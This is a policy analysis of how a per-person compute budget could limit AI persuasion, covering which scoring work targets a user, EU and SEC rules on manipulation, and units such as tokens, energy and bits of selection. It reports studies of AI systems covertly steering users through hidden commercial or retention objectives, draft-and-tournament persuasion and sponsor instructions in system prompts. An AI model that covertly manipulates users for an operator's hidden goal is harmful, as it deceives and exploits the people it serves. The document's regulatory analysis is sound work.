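This test identifies a laptop scorer that maximizes the operator's commission, and it is easy to apply to the donor's letter. It is harder to apply where the interests of the user and the firm overlap. A subscription service earns more when its customers are satisfied, so even an honest measure of helpfulness also serves the firm. The SEC proposed handling this in two steps. According to KPMG's summary, any consideration of the firm's interest would create a conflict, but the firm would have to act only if it put its own interest ahead of the investor's.

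Critics still found the proposal far too broad. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Predictive Tech Ban Causes Confusion for Investment Advisers* objected that it could capture anything that "takes into consideration" a firm's interests. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda pointed out that even a simple electronic calculator could qualify as a covered technology, according to Willkie's *The SEC Proposes Conflicts Rules to Confront the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* noted that spreadsheet models were among the examples of covered technology. The SEC withdrew the proposal and several others on June 12, 2025, in a notice also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). It said it did not intend to issue a final rule, so no one knows how the two-step approach would have worked in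 practice.

Users can also have conflicting goals, such as wanting to spend less time on an app and wanting to watch one more video. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that platforms could ask people, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have the recommender take the answer into account. An auditor could then compare the scorer with these answers, though a platform that earns money from attention has a reason not to ask.

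### Quality or reaction

Some scorers measure a property of the answer, such as whether a laptop costs less than $1,200 or a program passes its tests. Others, such as the reward model in the British political experiments, predict how the subject will react. An auditor could often tell which kind a scorer is from its code and training data, without deciding whose interests matter most.

Unfortunately, many useful services also involve predicting reactions. A tutor has to guess which explanation a pupil will understand, and an editor where a reader will get lost. The problem is more general for most chatbots, because developers commonly train them on a reward function learned from people's feedback, which teaches them to give answers people approve of. Carroll and colleagues mention a suggestion that this may explain why chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong. A scorer labeled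 "helpfulness" may therefore partly measure what people like to hear.

A true answer can also be harmful. Carroll and colleagues observe that telling somebody about recent crashes may be enough to stop them boarding a plane. Qiu and Mei describe an experiment by Tohidi and colleagues in which AI-written articles shifted readers' attitudes to policy by emphasizing different facts, all of them accurate. This test counts the search if an operator ranks true facts by how strongly they are predicted to sway the reader, but misses it if the operator ranks them by how much an advertiser has paid, because the payment is not a prediction about the reader.

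### Whether the user knew and agreed

Many definitions of manipulation depend on secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. On this view, consent can excuse quite extreme techniques. In guidance discussed below, the European Commission would not consider a language-learning app's subliminal cues manipulative if the app is open about them and the learner freely chooses to use it.

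A consent test would have counted every draft in the Zurich experiment and every covert argument in the eight-week assistant study as work aimed at the user. But operators can get users to agree to things they don't understand well. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Rules on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Use of Predictive Data* (2023), the SEC doubted that disclosure would protect investors from systems that interact with them often, draw on large datasets and keep learning their preferences. An accurate notice might be long, technical and constantly changing. Labels within an answer could be simpler and would tell many people something they hadn't noticed. Qiu and Mei cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which 49% of users failed to detect ads in a chatbot's replies.

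But people may not be able to resist influence even when they know about it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. For a per-person budget, consent has to come from the person being modeled, so a charity would need the donor's agreement, not just its staff's.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the four tests to systems an auditor might encounter. The last column gives a reasonable way to treat each system under a compute budget. No single test would produce that treatment in every row.

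| Case | Who started it? | Whose goal? | What does the scorer measure? | Did the subject know and agree? | Treatment under a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research report with a sponsored recommendation | The user | The user's for the research, the sponsor's for the recommendation | Relevance, plus a bid or the chance of a purchase | Only with a clear label | Exempt the research; count any search for the wording most likely to sell |
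| Tutor modeling a pupil's mistakes | The pupil, a parent or a school | The pupil's | Likely errors and expected learning | Usually, though a parent may decide | Exempt |
| Overnight processing of an assistant's memory | The operator | Depends on the later use | Accuracy of the notes, or reactions to future messages | Perhaps, if the user turned memory on | Exempt requested notes; count rehearsed pitches |
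| Self-harm or age classifier | The operator, sometimes under a legal duty | The user's safety, or compliance | Accuracy of the classification | Often only in general terms | Exempt, unless the result feeds persuasion |
| Fraud detection | The bank or shop | The firm's and honest customers' | Accuracy of the warning | In general terms; a fraudster would refuse | Exempt, unless the result feeds persuasion |
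| Companion app choosing a message to keep a user from leaving | The operator, within a chat the user began | The operator's | The chance that the user stays | Rarely | Count |

In a sponsored report, paid influence over the sources is easy to confuse with extra modeling of the reader. Many systems retrieve documents and rank them by relevance before writing. Qiu and Mei describe how an advertiser's payment could raise a document's score at this stage, so that the finished report reads as independent even though its sources are not. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it involves no extra modeling of the reader, so rules on advertising disclosure suit it better than a cap on computation. A per-person budget becomes relevant when the system also predicts whether this reader will buy, or tests several versions of the recommendation on a simulation of them.

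Predicting the pupil's reaction is the service a tutor provides. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of math exercises. It is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without that incentive. The exemption should cover the reaction the pupil came for, which is learning math. If the same company starts choosing exercises that make a parent more likely to renew the subscription, it has changed the scorer, and the computation should count even though the pupil still sees math exercises.

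Overnight memory processing can reveal more than the user realizes. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) warns that a model with access to several parts of someone's life may infer attributes they never disclosed. The cookie opinion suggests a practical boundary. A login that lasts after the browser closes isn't automatically exempt from consent, but a "remember me" checkbox is enough to obtain it. An assistant could have a similar switch for keeping notes between sessions, and turning it on would not authorize the operator to test sales pitches against the stored profile.

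Safety classifiers and fraud detectors make predictions about people who did not ask for them. Counting this work toward the limit would give operators a reason to skip a self-harm check when a user is close to it. But any exemption should depend on how each prediction is later used. An app can use a score showing that someone is distressed to offer a helpline, or to offer an expensive upgrade when that person is most likely to accept. The cookie opinion similarly exempts security cookies that protect a service the user requested, but not those that protect services the user did not request.

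Suppose a bank simulates how a customer would react to 20 different fraud warnings and sends the one most likely to stop a transfer to a scammer. This is person-directed by any definition, but most customers would probably welcome it. A regulator could exempt it by naming fraud prevention as a protected purpose in the rule, though there would be some argument about which purposes deserve an exemption.

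The companion app is the easiest case to judge. Even if the user opened the chat, they came for company, and the operator is running a search for messages that will keep them from closing the app. If the same operator offered a mode for people who had asked for help staying in touch with their friends, the messages might look similar, but the scorer would be quite different.

### Profiling and manipulation in law

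Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. Examples include analyzing or predicting their health, economic situation, preferences, interests and behavior. *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling*, a guide from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines it more simply as analyzing someone's personality, behavior, interests and habits to make predictions or decisions about them.

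Most or all of the systems in the table would probably meet this definition. The definition doesn't depend on who asked for the prediction or who benefits, so a tutor that estimates a pupil's weak spots is profiling, and so is a companion app that estimates a user's loneliness. Recital 71, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, concerns the narrower set of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A fraud system that blocks someone's account might qualify, but choosing between two versions of a fundraising letter probably wouldn't.

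The definition of profiling is also too narrow in one respect. The system in the Zurich experiment wrote its generic replies without a profile, so it is hard to call them an evaluation of the person. A budget based only on profiling would miss the drafts and the tournament used to produce those replies.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions are both met. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting behavior must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

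The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) are not binding, but they give the fullest official account of these terms. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The prohibition can apply even if people are aware of the influence, because they may be unable to resist it. One example of a prohibited system is one that causes significant harm by tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Ordinary personalized advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and the Commission associates lawful persuasion with openness, informed choice and benefits to both sides. Of the four tests, whose goal the computation serves and whether the person agreed to it therefore matter a good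 deal in the guidelines, while who started it hardly matters.

The harm requirement leaves a lot of persuasion outside the prohibition, as two of the Commission's examples show. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially contributes to suicidal behavior can fall under the prohibition. An app that uses human-like design to increase engagement does not, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The app in the table could therefore use a lot of computation to keep one user from leaving and still be lawful under this article.

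Akbulut and colleagues, in their work on Gemini 3 Pro, distinguish harm caused by the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome, and they classify the AI Act as mainly concerned with outcomes. A per-person compute budget would restrict part of the process, before anyone could know whether a particular message had caused harm. It could apply to cases that the Act's prohibition doesn't reach, but it would need a justification other than preventing proven harm.

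### The dispute over intent

A regulator might want to limit computation only where a system intends to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. Intent is one of the main reasons they disagree. Carroll and colleagues organize the competing definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In their terms, a system has an incentive to influence someone if influencing them would increase its reward during training. It has intent if its behavior can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that influence serves an objective. Their account concerns the system's behavior, and designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

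There are good arguments for and against requiring intent in a definition of manipulation. Without that requirement, a system that tries a misleading message once, at random, could count as manipulative even if it never repeats it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* favored including intent for roughly this reason, to separate accidents from a systematic pattern. But there is no agreed way to measure intent in a language model, and no agreement on how much of it should be enough. Financial regulators differ on intent even for human traders. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

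In the Commission's view, a provider's or deployer's intent to distort behavior is enough to satisfy that part of the prohibition but isn't necessary. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by exploiting human feedback, for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues. The Commission treats merely incidental manipulation differently if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also interprets the prohibition as applying without intent to manipulate.

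Incentives are more useful than intent for setting a budget. Carroll and colleagues explain how to represent them in a causal influence diagram, which links a system's actions to the things they affect and then to the system's reward. If one route to the reward passes through a person's behavior, the system has an incentive to change that behavior. When the laptop search is scored on sales, it has this incentive because the route runs from the message to the purchase to the score. When it is scored on fit, the route runs from the message to the laptop's specifications to the score, without passing through the user's reaction. The incentive is enough reason to limit search, even though it doesn't prove that the system manipulates anyone.

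*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a similarly concrete definition of intent from Ward and colleagues. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For the laptop scorer, an auditor could treat every draft as equally likely to produce a sale and see whether the winning draft changes.

Suppose that three drafts recommend different laptops, and the scorer adds the chance of a purchase to a rating for fit:

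| Draft | Fit | Chance of purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

Draft B wins, but draft A wins if the auditor gives all three drafts the same chance of purchase, so the prediction about the user changed the recommendation. If purchases had, say, a fifth of the weight, A would win both times. Repeating this test on several thousand stored requests would show how often the reaction term determined what people saw.

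The check would also flag the tutor, who would have less reason to prefer one explanation if the pupil were certain to learn from all of them. It can show that influencing the person was a reason for the choice, but not whether the person wanted to be influenced. To decide on an exemption, the regulator still needs to know the user's goal and whether they consented.

### One call, two purposes

The strongest objection to a per-person budget is that work for the user and work aimed at the user often can't be separated. While answering the laptop question, a model may infer that the user worries about money. It can use that inference to find a cheaper laptop, to present a sponsored one as good value, or to do both in the same sentence. There is no way to count 300 of the tokens as work for the user and 200 as work for the seller. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that when language models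 were instructed to include advertising in their answers, performance fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so one model can evidently do both jobs at once without becoming noticeably worse at the user's.

Checking finished messages for manipulative language doesn't seem to work very well, though it would avoid the need to divide the tokens. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice over five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as encouraging dependence on AI or riskier investments, and in others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit people. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The results of four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues also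 cite work by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics, so a message can apparently serve a hidden goal without containing anything that looks suspicious.

The better reply is to regulate the program that ranks the drafts, which avoids having to decide which words in a draft were helpful. If that program rewards the subject's predicted reaction, the drafts and the computation used to rank them count toward the limit, unless the subject asked for that reaction or the rule exempts its purpose. *LERA* (2026) describes an advertising auction for chatbots in which a language model judges how relevant each candidate is to the conversation, and the auction then factors in the advertiser's bid. An auditor could examine relevance and payment as separate inputs, and could check whether a predicted reaction is also an input.

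Under the cookie opinion, a cookie that serves several purposes is exempt only if each purpose would be exempt on its own. The Working Party expected this rule to encourage websites to use separate cookies, and the same approach would encourage operators to use separate scorers. For example, an assistant could choose among 16 draft laptop recommendations by fit alone, and none of them would count. It could then select a labeled advertisement in a separate step, where any search based on the user's predicted response would count. If it combined the two steps into one score, all 16 drafts would count.

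This separation resembles how large companies already sell ads in AI assistants. Qiu and Mei reviewed the public documentation in May 2026 and found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot put labeled ads below the answer, while Google placed them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. They found no production system with a disclosed auction for inserting paid content into the generated text itself. An auditor would at least know to examine the advertising step, though that step can still use a lot of information about one person. Copilot uses the whole conversation within a session to trigger ads, and personalized ads in ChatGPT may draw on past chats.

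Some systems have no separate scorer to examine. The operator can simply put a preference for a sponsor in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) explains that such a cue works because models give those instructions a privileged position, and reports that a user prompt of about 30 tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. For an auditor, the instruction takes the place of the scorer. They can read it, remove it and run the request again. This amounts to the comparison that Qiu and Mei use to define commercial influence:

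influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it),

where both probabilities concern the same user in the same situation. If the sponsored laptop appears in 60% of repeated answers with the instruction and 20% without it, the influence is 40 percentage points. That measures how far the instruction changes the recommendation. Whether the extra computation was directed at this person is still a matter of what the instruction told the model to predict or optimize.

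Separating the two is hardest when the objective is built into the model itself. Carroll and colleagues warn that examining the objective alone is often not enough, because the training data and other parts of training also shape what a system does. A company can test several versions of a chatbot, keep the one that retains the most users and repeat this for a year, without ever writing a retention scorer. The chatbot could then produce a goodbye message that urges the user to stay on its first attempt, using hardly any more computation than a neutral one. The Commission notes that a manipulative objective often doesn't appear in a product's documentation, so an auditor would need the records of how the company chose between versions. Comparing the model with a neutral one might also help, but Qiu and Mei consider defining a neutral baseline an open problem, since commercial bias and a model's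 ordinary habits both show up as differences in emphasis.

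## Choosing a unit of measurement

Once a regulator has decided which drafts and simulations to include, it needs a unit to count them in. The candidates are tokens, floating-point operations, time on a chip, energy, money, the number of messages compared, and the strength of the selection among them. None of the seven meets all three criteria for an ideal unit, which are that operators can measure it from records they already keep, that it will mean the same thing on chips five years from now, and that it rises and falls with influence.

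| Unit | Can an operator measure it? | Is it stable as hardware improves? | Does it track influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Yes, providers already bill by them | Mostly | Weakly |
| Floating-point operations | By estimate, if the model's size is known | Yes, but not as models become more efficient | Weakly |
| Chip time | For a whole machine; one person's share needs a rule | No | Very weakly |
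| Energy | For a whole machine; one person's share needs a rule | No | Very weakly |
| Money | Yes, if the operator buys inference from a provider | No | Very weakly |
| Candidates compared | Yes, if the operator logs its drafts | Yes | Better, with diminishing returns |
| Strength of selection | As an upper limit, from the number of candidates | Yes | Better, if the scorer predicts people well |

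### What counts as a token used

Providers already count tokens for billing, but they don't produce a single total. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose a way to check AI bills that records five numbers for every call. Suppose a fundraising system sends a model 12,000 tokens, of which the first 10,000 are a donor's old letters that it also sent an hour ago. The provider may have kept the model's intermediate results for those letters in a cache, so that the model doesn't have to process them again. The call might then produce these counts:

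| Category | Meaning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Text the model processes now | 2,000 |
| Cache reads | Earlier text whose stored results the model reuses | 10,000 |
| Cache writes | Text whose results the provider newly stores | 2,000 |
| Reasoning | Text generated while working towards the answer | 1,500 |
| Output | Text returned to the caller | 300 |

The five numbers add up to 15,800, but that total counts the 2,000 fresh tokens twice because the provider both processed and stored them. Reasoning and output can also overlap if the provider returns some of the reasoning. Du and colleagues leave such overlaps to the pricing rule, and a per-person budget would need its own rule. That rule could reasonably ignore cache writes and count each generated token once.

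It is harder to decide how to count cache reads. The model did little new work on the 10,000 tokens of old letters, but it used all of them to write to this donor. A rule meant to limit computation would discount these tokens steeply, but one meant to limit how intensively a system studies one person would count them in full.

Research on sharing AI servers fairly offers some ready-made formulas. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, wanted to stop one heavy client from slowing a server down for everybody else. Their scheduler keeps a running counter for each client and serves whoever has the lowest one next. They discuss four ways to calculate the counter: input tokens plus output tokens, floating-point operations, a weighted sum of input and output tokens, or any other function that rises with both. They mostly use the weighted sum,

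service = w₁ × input tokens + w₂ × output tokens,

because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time, which makes output more expensive.

The same counter could run for each subject instead of each client, but the token weights would need a different justification. Output tokens count for more because they put more load on a server, and there is no particular reason to think they put proportionately more pressure on a donor. An unweighted sum of input and output tokens would be easier to explain and leave less to dispute.

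Tokens are a fairly stable unit as hardware improves, because a 300-token letter is still 300 tokens on a faster chip. They are less stable between models. Each model family divides text differently, so the same letter can have different token counts. A budget would therefore need a reference tokenizer or a conversion table. The bigger weakness is that a token count doesn't reflect the difference in persuasiveness between models described earlier.

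### From tokens to operations

Floating-point operations would at least distinguish a large model from a small one, and they are the unit that regulators already use for training. A common estimate for inference is

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains. (Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters.) "Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so each token takes about 810 billion operations.

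The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives a fuller formula for one token:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 4TLd,

where N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in the context, L the number of layers and d the combined width of the attention heads in a layer. With Llama's 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the attention term equals the first term at a context of about 98,000 tokens. For a reply to a Reddit post it is negligible, but for years of somebody's messages it can dominate. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) applies this kind of calculation to a one-million-token input for the 405-billion-parameter model. The simple formula gives 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, and attention adds another 4.1 × 10¹⁸, so the simple formula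 misses about five sixths of the work.

Even the attention term depends on a convention. Tokens in a language model don't attend to later tokens, so half of the possible pairs are irrelevant, and efficient software skips them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several published formulas and finds that the most important difference is how they treat attention, because some count the skipped half and others don't. A regulator would have to choose one of these conventions, and there is no existing legal definition for inference to copy.

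The estimate also counts cached input as if the model had processed it again, and it doesn't distinguish precise arithmetic from the less demanding 8-bit arithmetic that many systems use. Companies also often keep the size of their commercial models secret. An operator that rents such a model can report its tokens but can't convert them to operations without the provider's help.

The more serious problem with counting operations is that an operator could meet a strict limit by switching to a small model with a good scorer, and might lose little or no influence. In the British experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught up with GPT-4o by using selection. For the same number of tokens, that model needs about a fiftieth of the operations of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

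### Time, energy and money

Chip time, energy and money measure the resources an operator uses for inference. All three vary with the equipment, and a person's share of a machine is hard to define.

A faster chip does the same work in less time, so a limit of ten chip-seconds per person would permit more modeling every year. Energy use also depends on the equipment, even when the donor would receive the same letter. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy three Nvidia chips needed to read a model's parameters from memory. The H100 used 0.17 to 0.21 joules per gigabyte, the older A800 used 0.21 to 0.27, and the newer RTX PRO 6000 used 0.25 to 0.28. Spreading a model over two or four H100s made it faster but raised the energy for the same work by 18% to 40%.

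There is no settled definition of the energy to divide among requests. A chip with a model loaded draws power even when idle. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracted this idle power on the grounds that no request caused it. Three months later, several of the same researchers included it for the time the chip was working, and it made up 24% to 46% of the energy in those experiments.

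Money is easier to understand, and spending reveals something about how much an operator hopes to gain, because the operator decides how much to spend on a donor by comparing the cost with the expected donation. But a cap in dollars would allow more computation as prices fell. The price of output tokens relative to input tokens also changes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving*, counted an output token as two input tokens, based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4. By late 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues were counting it as five, based on the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines pays no price per token and would have to invent an internal one.

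### One person's share of a busy chip

Time and energy are also hard to attribute to one person, because AI servers usually process many requests together in a batch. At each step, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them to advance every request in the batch, often by one token each. The chip reports only its total energy use. The readings Luo, Wang and colleagues used update ten times a second, while a typical step took 6.7 milliseconds, so each reading covers about 15 steps and everyone whose requests were in them.

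The standard way to divide a shared cost fairly is the Shapley value, from game theory. It imagines the requests joining the batch one at a time, records how much energy each adds, and averages the result over every possible order. To measure this directly, researchers have to run every possible subset of the batch: 255 runs for 8 requests, and more than four billion for 32. Luo, Wang and colleagues found a shortcut. The energy of a step is a fixed amount *a*, mostly for reading the parameters, plus an amount for each request's own work. If the requests are all present from the start, the Shapley value of a request is

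share = its own energy + the sum of a/m over all the steps it takes part in,

where m is the number of requests in the step. They checked the method against 529,513 measured runs, and for batches of 8 to 256 requests that started together, its error was between 0.4% and 4.3%. Splitting the energy by tokens gave errors of 13% to 61%. (These percentages count each misplaced joule twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.)

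Dividing a batch's energy among requests by token count can overstate the energy used for profiling. In one batch, a request had 4,157 input tokens and only 124 output tokens, much like a call that reads somebody's history and returns a few guesses about them. The token split assigned it 356 joules, but its Shapley share was 127 joules. In the earlier work, Luo, Li and colleagues found that token splits assigned roughly a quarter of a batch's energy to the wrong requests on average. Token splits were much more accurate for ordinary chat, where the requests were fairly similar.

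So an operator could measure a person's share of the energy quite accurately, and the software adds less than 1% to the time of each step. But the share would still depend on other people's requests. When Luo, Wang and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, their fair shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. A letter written at a busy hour would use less of a donor's energy budget than an identical letter written at night. Dividing by time can be worse. In one example, the chip took 158 milliseconds to read a 7,142-token input while two other requests were in the batch. Dividing the shared power equally over that time would attribute much of the energy used for the reading to the other two requests.

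The result also depends on whether the regulator divides a step's fixed energy among requests or among people. Suppose a step contains 16 drafts for one donor and one draft for each of 16 other people. If the regulator divides the energy equally among the 32 requests, the first donor's share is 50%. If the regulator divides it equally among the 17 people, that share is about 6%, and the operator has an incentive to run more drafts for one person. A per-person budget should clearly divide the energy by request, although the mathematics doesn't require it.

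Caching creates similar choices. Suppose a charity sends the same 20,000-token fundraising manual with every request, for 10,000 donors, and the provider processes it once and keeps the result. Cao and colleagues count shared text once, when the server first computes it, which would assign the entire manual to the first donor. Luo, Wang and colleagues split it equally among the requests that use it, which comes to two tokens each if there is one request per donor. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, focus on memory and count stored text toward the client that used it last. A simple count of input would record 20,000 tokens for every donor. To measure the compute spent modeling one person, it probably makes sense to leave the manual out, because the computation would be the same whoever the donor was.

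A shared model of users is harder to exclude from the count. A charity might simulate "retired teachers who gave last spring" and use the results for 4,000 people. If it divides the compute by 4,000, each person's share is tiny, and it could make any share tiny by defining a large enough group. If it counts all the compute for each person, its records would show 4,000 times as much as it used. A workable compromise would be to exclude the compute used to build the group model, as with training a reward model, but count each use of the model to choose a message for a particular person. The charity would also need to show that the group is not just a few people, such as a married couple.

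Tokens avoid most of these problems because the number of tokens in a request hardly depends on who else is using the chip. Other users can affect it slightly, since batching changes how the arithmetic is rounded, which occasionally changes the model's output. This is a strong reason to prefer tokens, or operations estimated from tokens, to measured energy or time for a budget that has to treat two donors alike.

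### A persuasion run and a research task

A rough calculation shows how little compute a persuasion run can use. It assumes a system like the Zurich team's that runs entirely on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the team's models. The lengths below are also assumptions.

| Step | Assumed work | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Read 100 posts and comments of about 100 tokens each | 10,000 |
| Drafts | 16 times: read 800 tokens of post and instructions, write 300 | 17,600 |
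| Tournament | 15 times: read 800 tokens of post and instructions and two drafts of 300 | 21,000 |
| Total | | 48,600 |

The run uses about 49,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 405 billion parameters would perform 2 × 405 billion × 48,600 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Some 250 million runs of this size would reach the European Union's threshold for training compute.

The total depends somewhat on the counting rules. If each output token counts as five input tokens, the total rises to about 68,000. If the provider caches the repeated post and instructions, the model processes only about 25,000 tokens. Reasoning could make a larger difference, because a judge that generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before each of the 15 comparisons would add 30,000. Putting all 100 posts and comments into every drafting request, instead of a short profile, would add 160,000 tokens,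 most of them cache reads.

Suppose the same person asks an assistant to research a medical condition, and it uses one million tokens reading papers and writing a report, about 20 times as many as the persuasion run used. A regulator could avoid the difficulty of separating work for the user from work aimed at the user by capping everything an operator runs for or about one person. But a cap high enough for the research task would also allow 20 persuasion runs, or a single search that chooses the best of nearly 400 drafts. Preventing even a second persuasion run would require a cap so low that an assistant couldn't finish reading an ordinary novel.

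Counting operations would make the problem worse if the assistant kept all its reading in one context. With attention included, the research task could take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 125 times as many as the persuasion run. Because legitimate work is often long and a persuasive message can be short, a limit on total volume is unlikely to separate them, so a budget has to count only the part of the work directed at the person.

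### Counting the candidates

The number of candidates compared is closer to what a per-person budget is meant to limit. A set of 16 drafts counts the same on any chip and with any model. The earlier estimate of the gain from selection also depends directly on this number.

A count of candidates would need rules for partial drafts, revisions and simulated conversations, because operators can search without producing a list of finished drafts. They can score a message paragraph by paragraph, keeping the best version of each before the model continues. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off with a tenth as many candidates. A system could also generate one draft at a time and stop at the first that scores above a threshold, so the number of drafts would vary from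 message to message.

Strength of selection is an attempt to put these methods on one scale. It asks how far the messages that an operator sends differ from those the model would have sent without any selection. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each message with and without selection:

KL = Σ P(message, selected) × log [P(message, selected) / P(message, unselected)].

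The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Sending only messages from the top half of the scorer's ranking is one bit of selection, and sending only the top quarter is two. If the operator sends the same mix of messages it would have sent anyway, the result is zero.

For best-of-n selection there is a simple formula. Rank every message the model might write from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) according to the scorer. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, but the best of n drafts tends to fall near the top, at rank u with probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. Comparing the two distributions gives

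KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

measured with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For 16 drafts the limit is 2.6 bits, about as selective as sending only messages from the top 16%.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long used as if it were exact, is only an upper limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit by another route. The limit is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same thing twice, as is normal for a letter or a Reddit comment, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If a model writes only two messages, each half the time, selection can never exceed one bit, even with a million drafts.

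The table extends the persuasion example to larger searches, using the same assumed lengths. The last column gives the highest possible chance that the selected message scores higher than a single random draft. Beirami and colleagues show that this limit is n/(n + 1).

| Drafts | Tokens | Operations | Selection, at most | Chance of beating one random draft, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,100 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 0 bits | 50% |
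| 16 | 48,600 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 bits | 94% |
| 64 | 168,600 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 bits | 98% |
| 256 | 648,600 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 bits | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 bits | 99.9% |

Selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts, so doubling the number of drafts adds about one bit. A limit of five bits would allow 86 drafts, and a limit of six would allow 173. A small change in the limit therefore makes a large difference to how much compute an operator may use. By the earlier estimate, the expected gain in persuasiveness grows even more slowly than the number of bits.

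The amount of selection also depends on the search method. An operator who generates drafts until one scores in the top sixteenth needs 16 on average, the same number as in the Zurich tournament, but applies four bits of selection instead of 2.6. Two operators could therefore report the same average number of drafts and the same computation even though one applied noticeably more selection.

### Hard selection for what?

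Ordinary advertising shows why bits aren't enough on their own either. Suppose an advertising system draws 1,000 candidate ads from a much larger pool and picks the one a person is most likely to click. By the same formula, this is up to 8.5 bits of selection, far more than in the Zurich-style run. (If the 1,000 ads were the entire pool and the alternative was to pick one at random, it would be about 10 bits.) Yet the system could do this with a ranking model that has 100 million parameters and reads 50 tokens per ad, which would need about 10¹³ operations, roughly 1/4,000 as many as the persuasion run.

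A limit in operations would not affect this advertising system, while a limit in bits would restrict it before the Zurich team's persuasion system. Neither result is much evidence of which system has more influence. The ad system chooses very selectively, but among banners that other people wrote and that the person will mostly scroll past, whereas the persuasion system chooses among 16 arguments written in reply to something the person has just said.

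Bits measure how hard a system selects, but not what it selects for. An assistant that chooses the best of 16 laptop recommendations performs up to 2.6 bits of selection whether it scores them on fit or on the chance of a sale. The formula also doesn't account for the scorer's ability. An operator that ranked 1,000 drafts at random would appear to have used 8.5 bits, although its messages would be no different from unselected ones. With the same number of drafts, a scorer slightly better than random would get the same figure as an excellent one.

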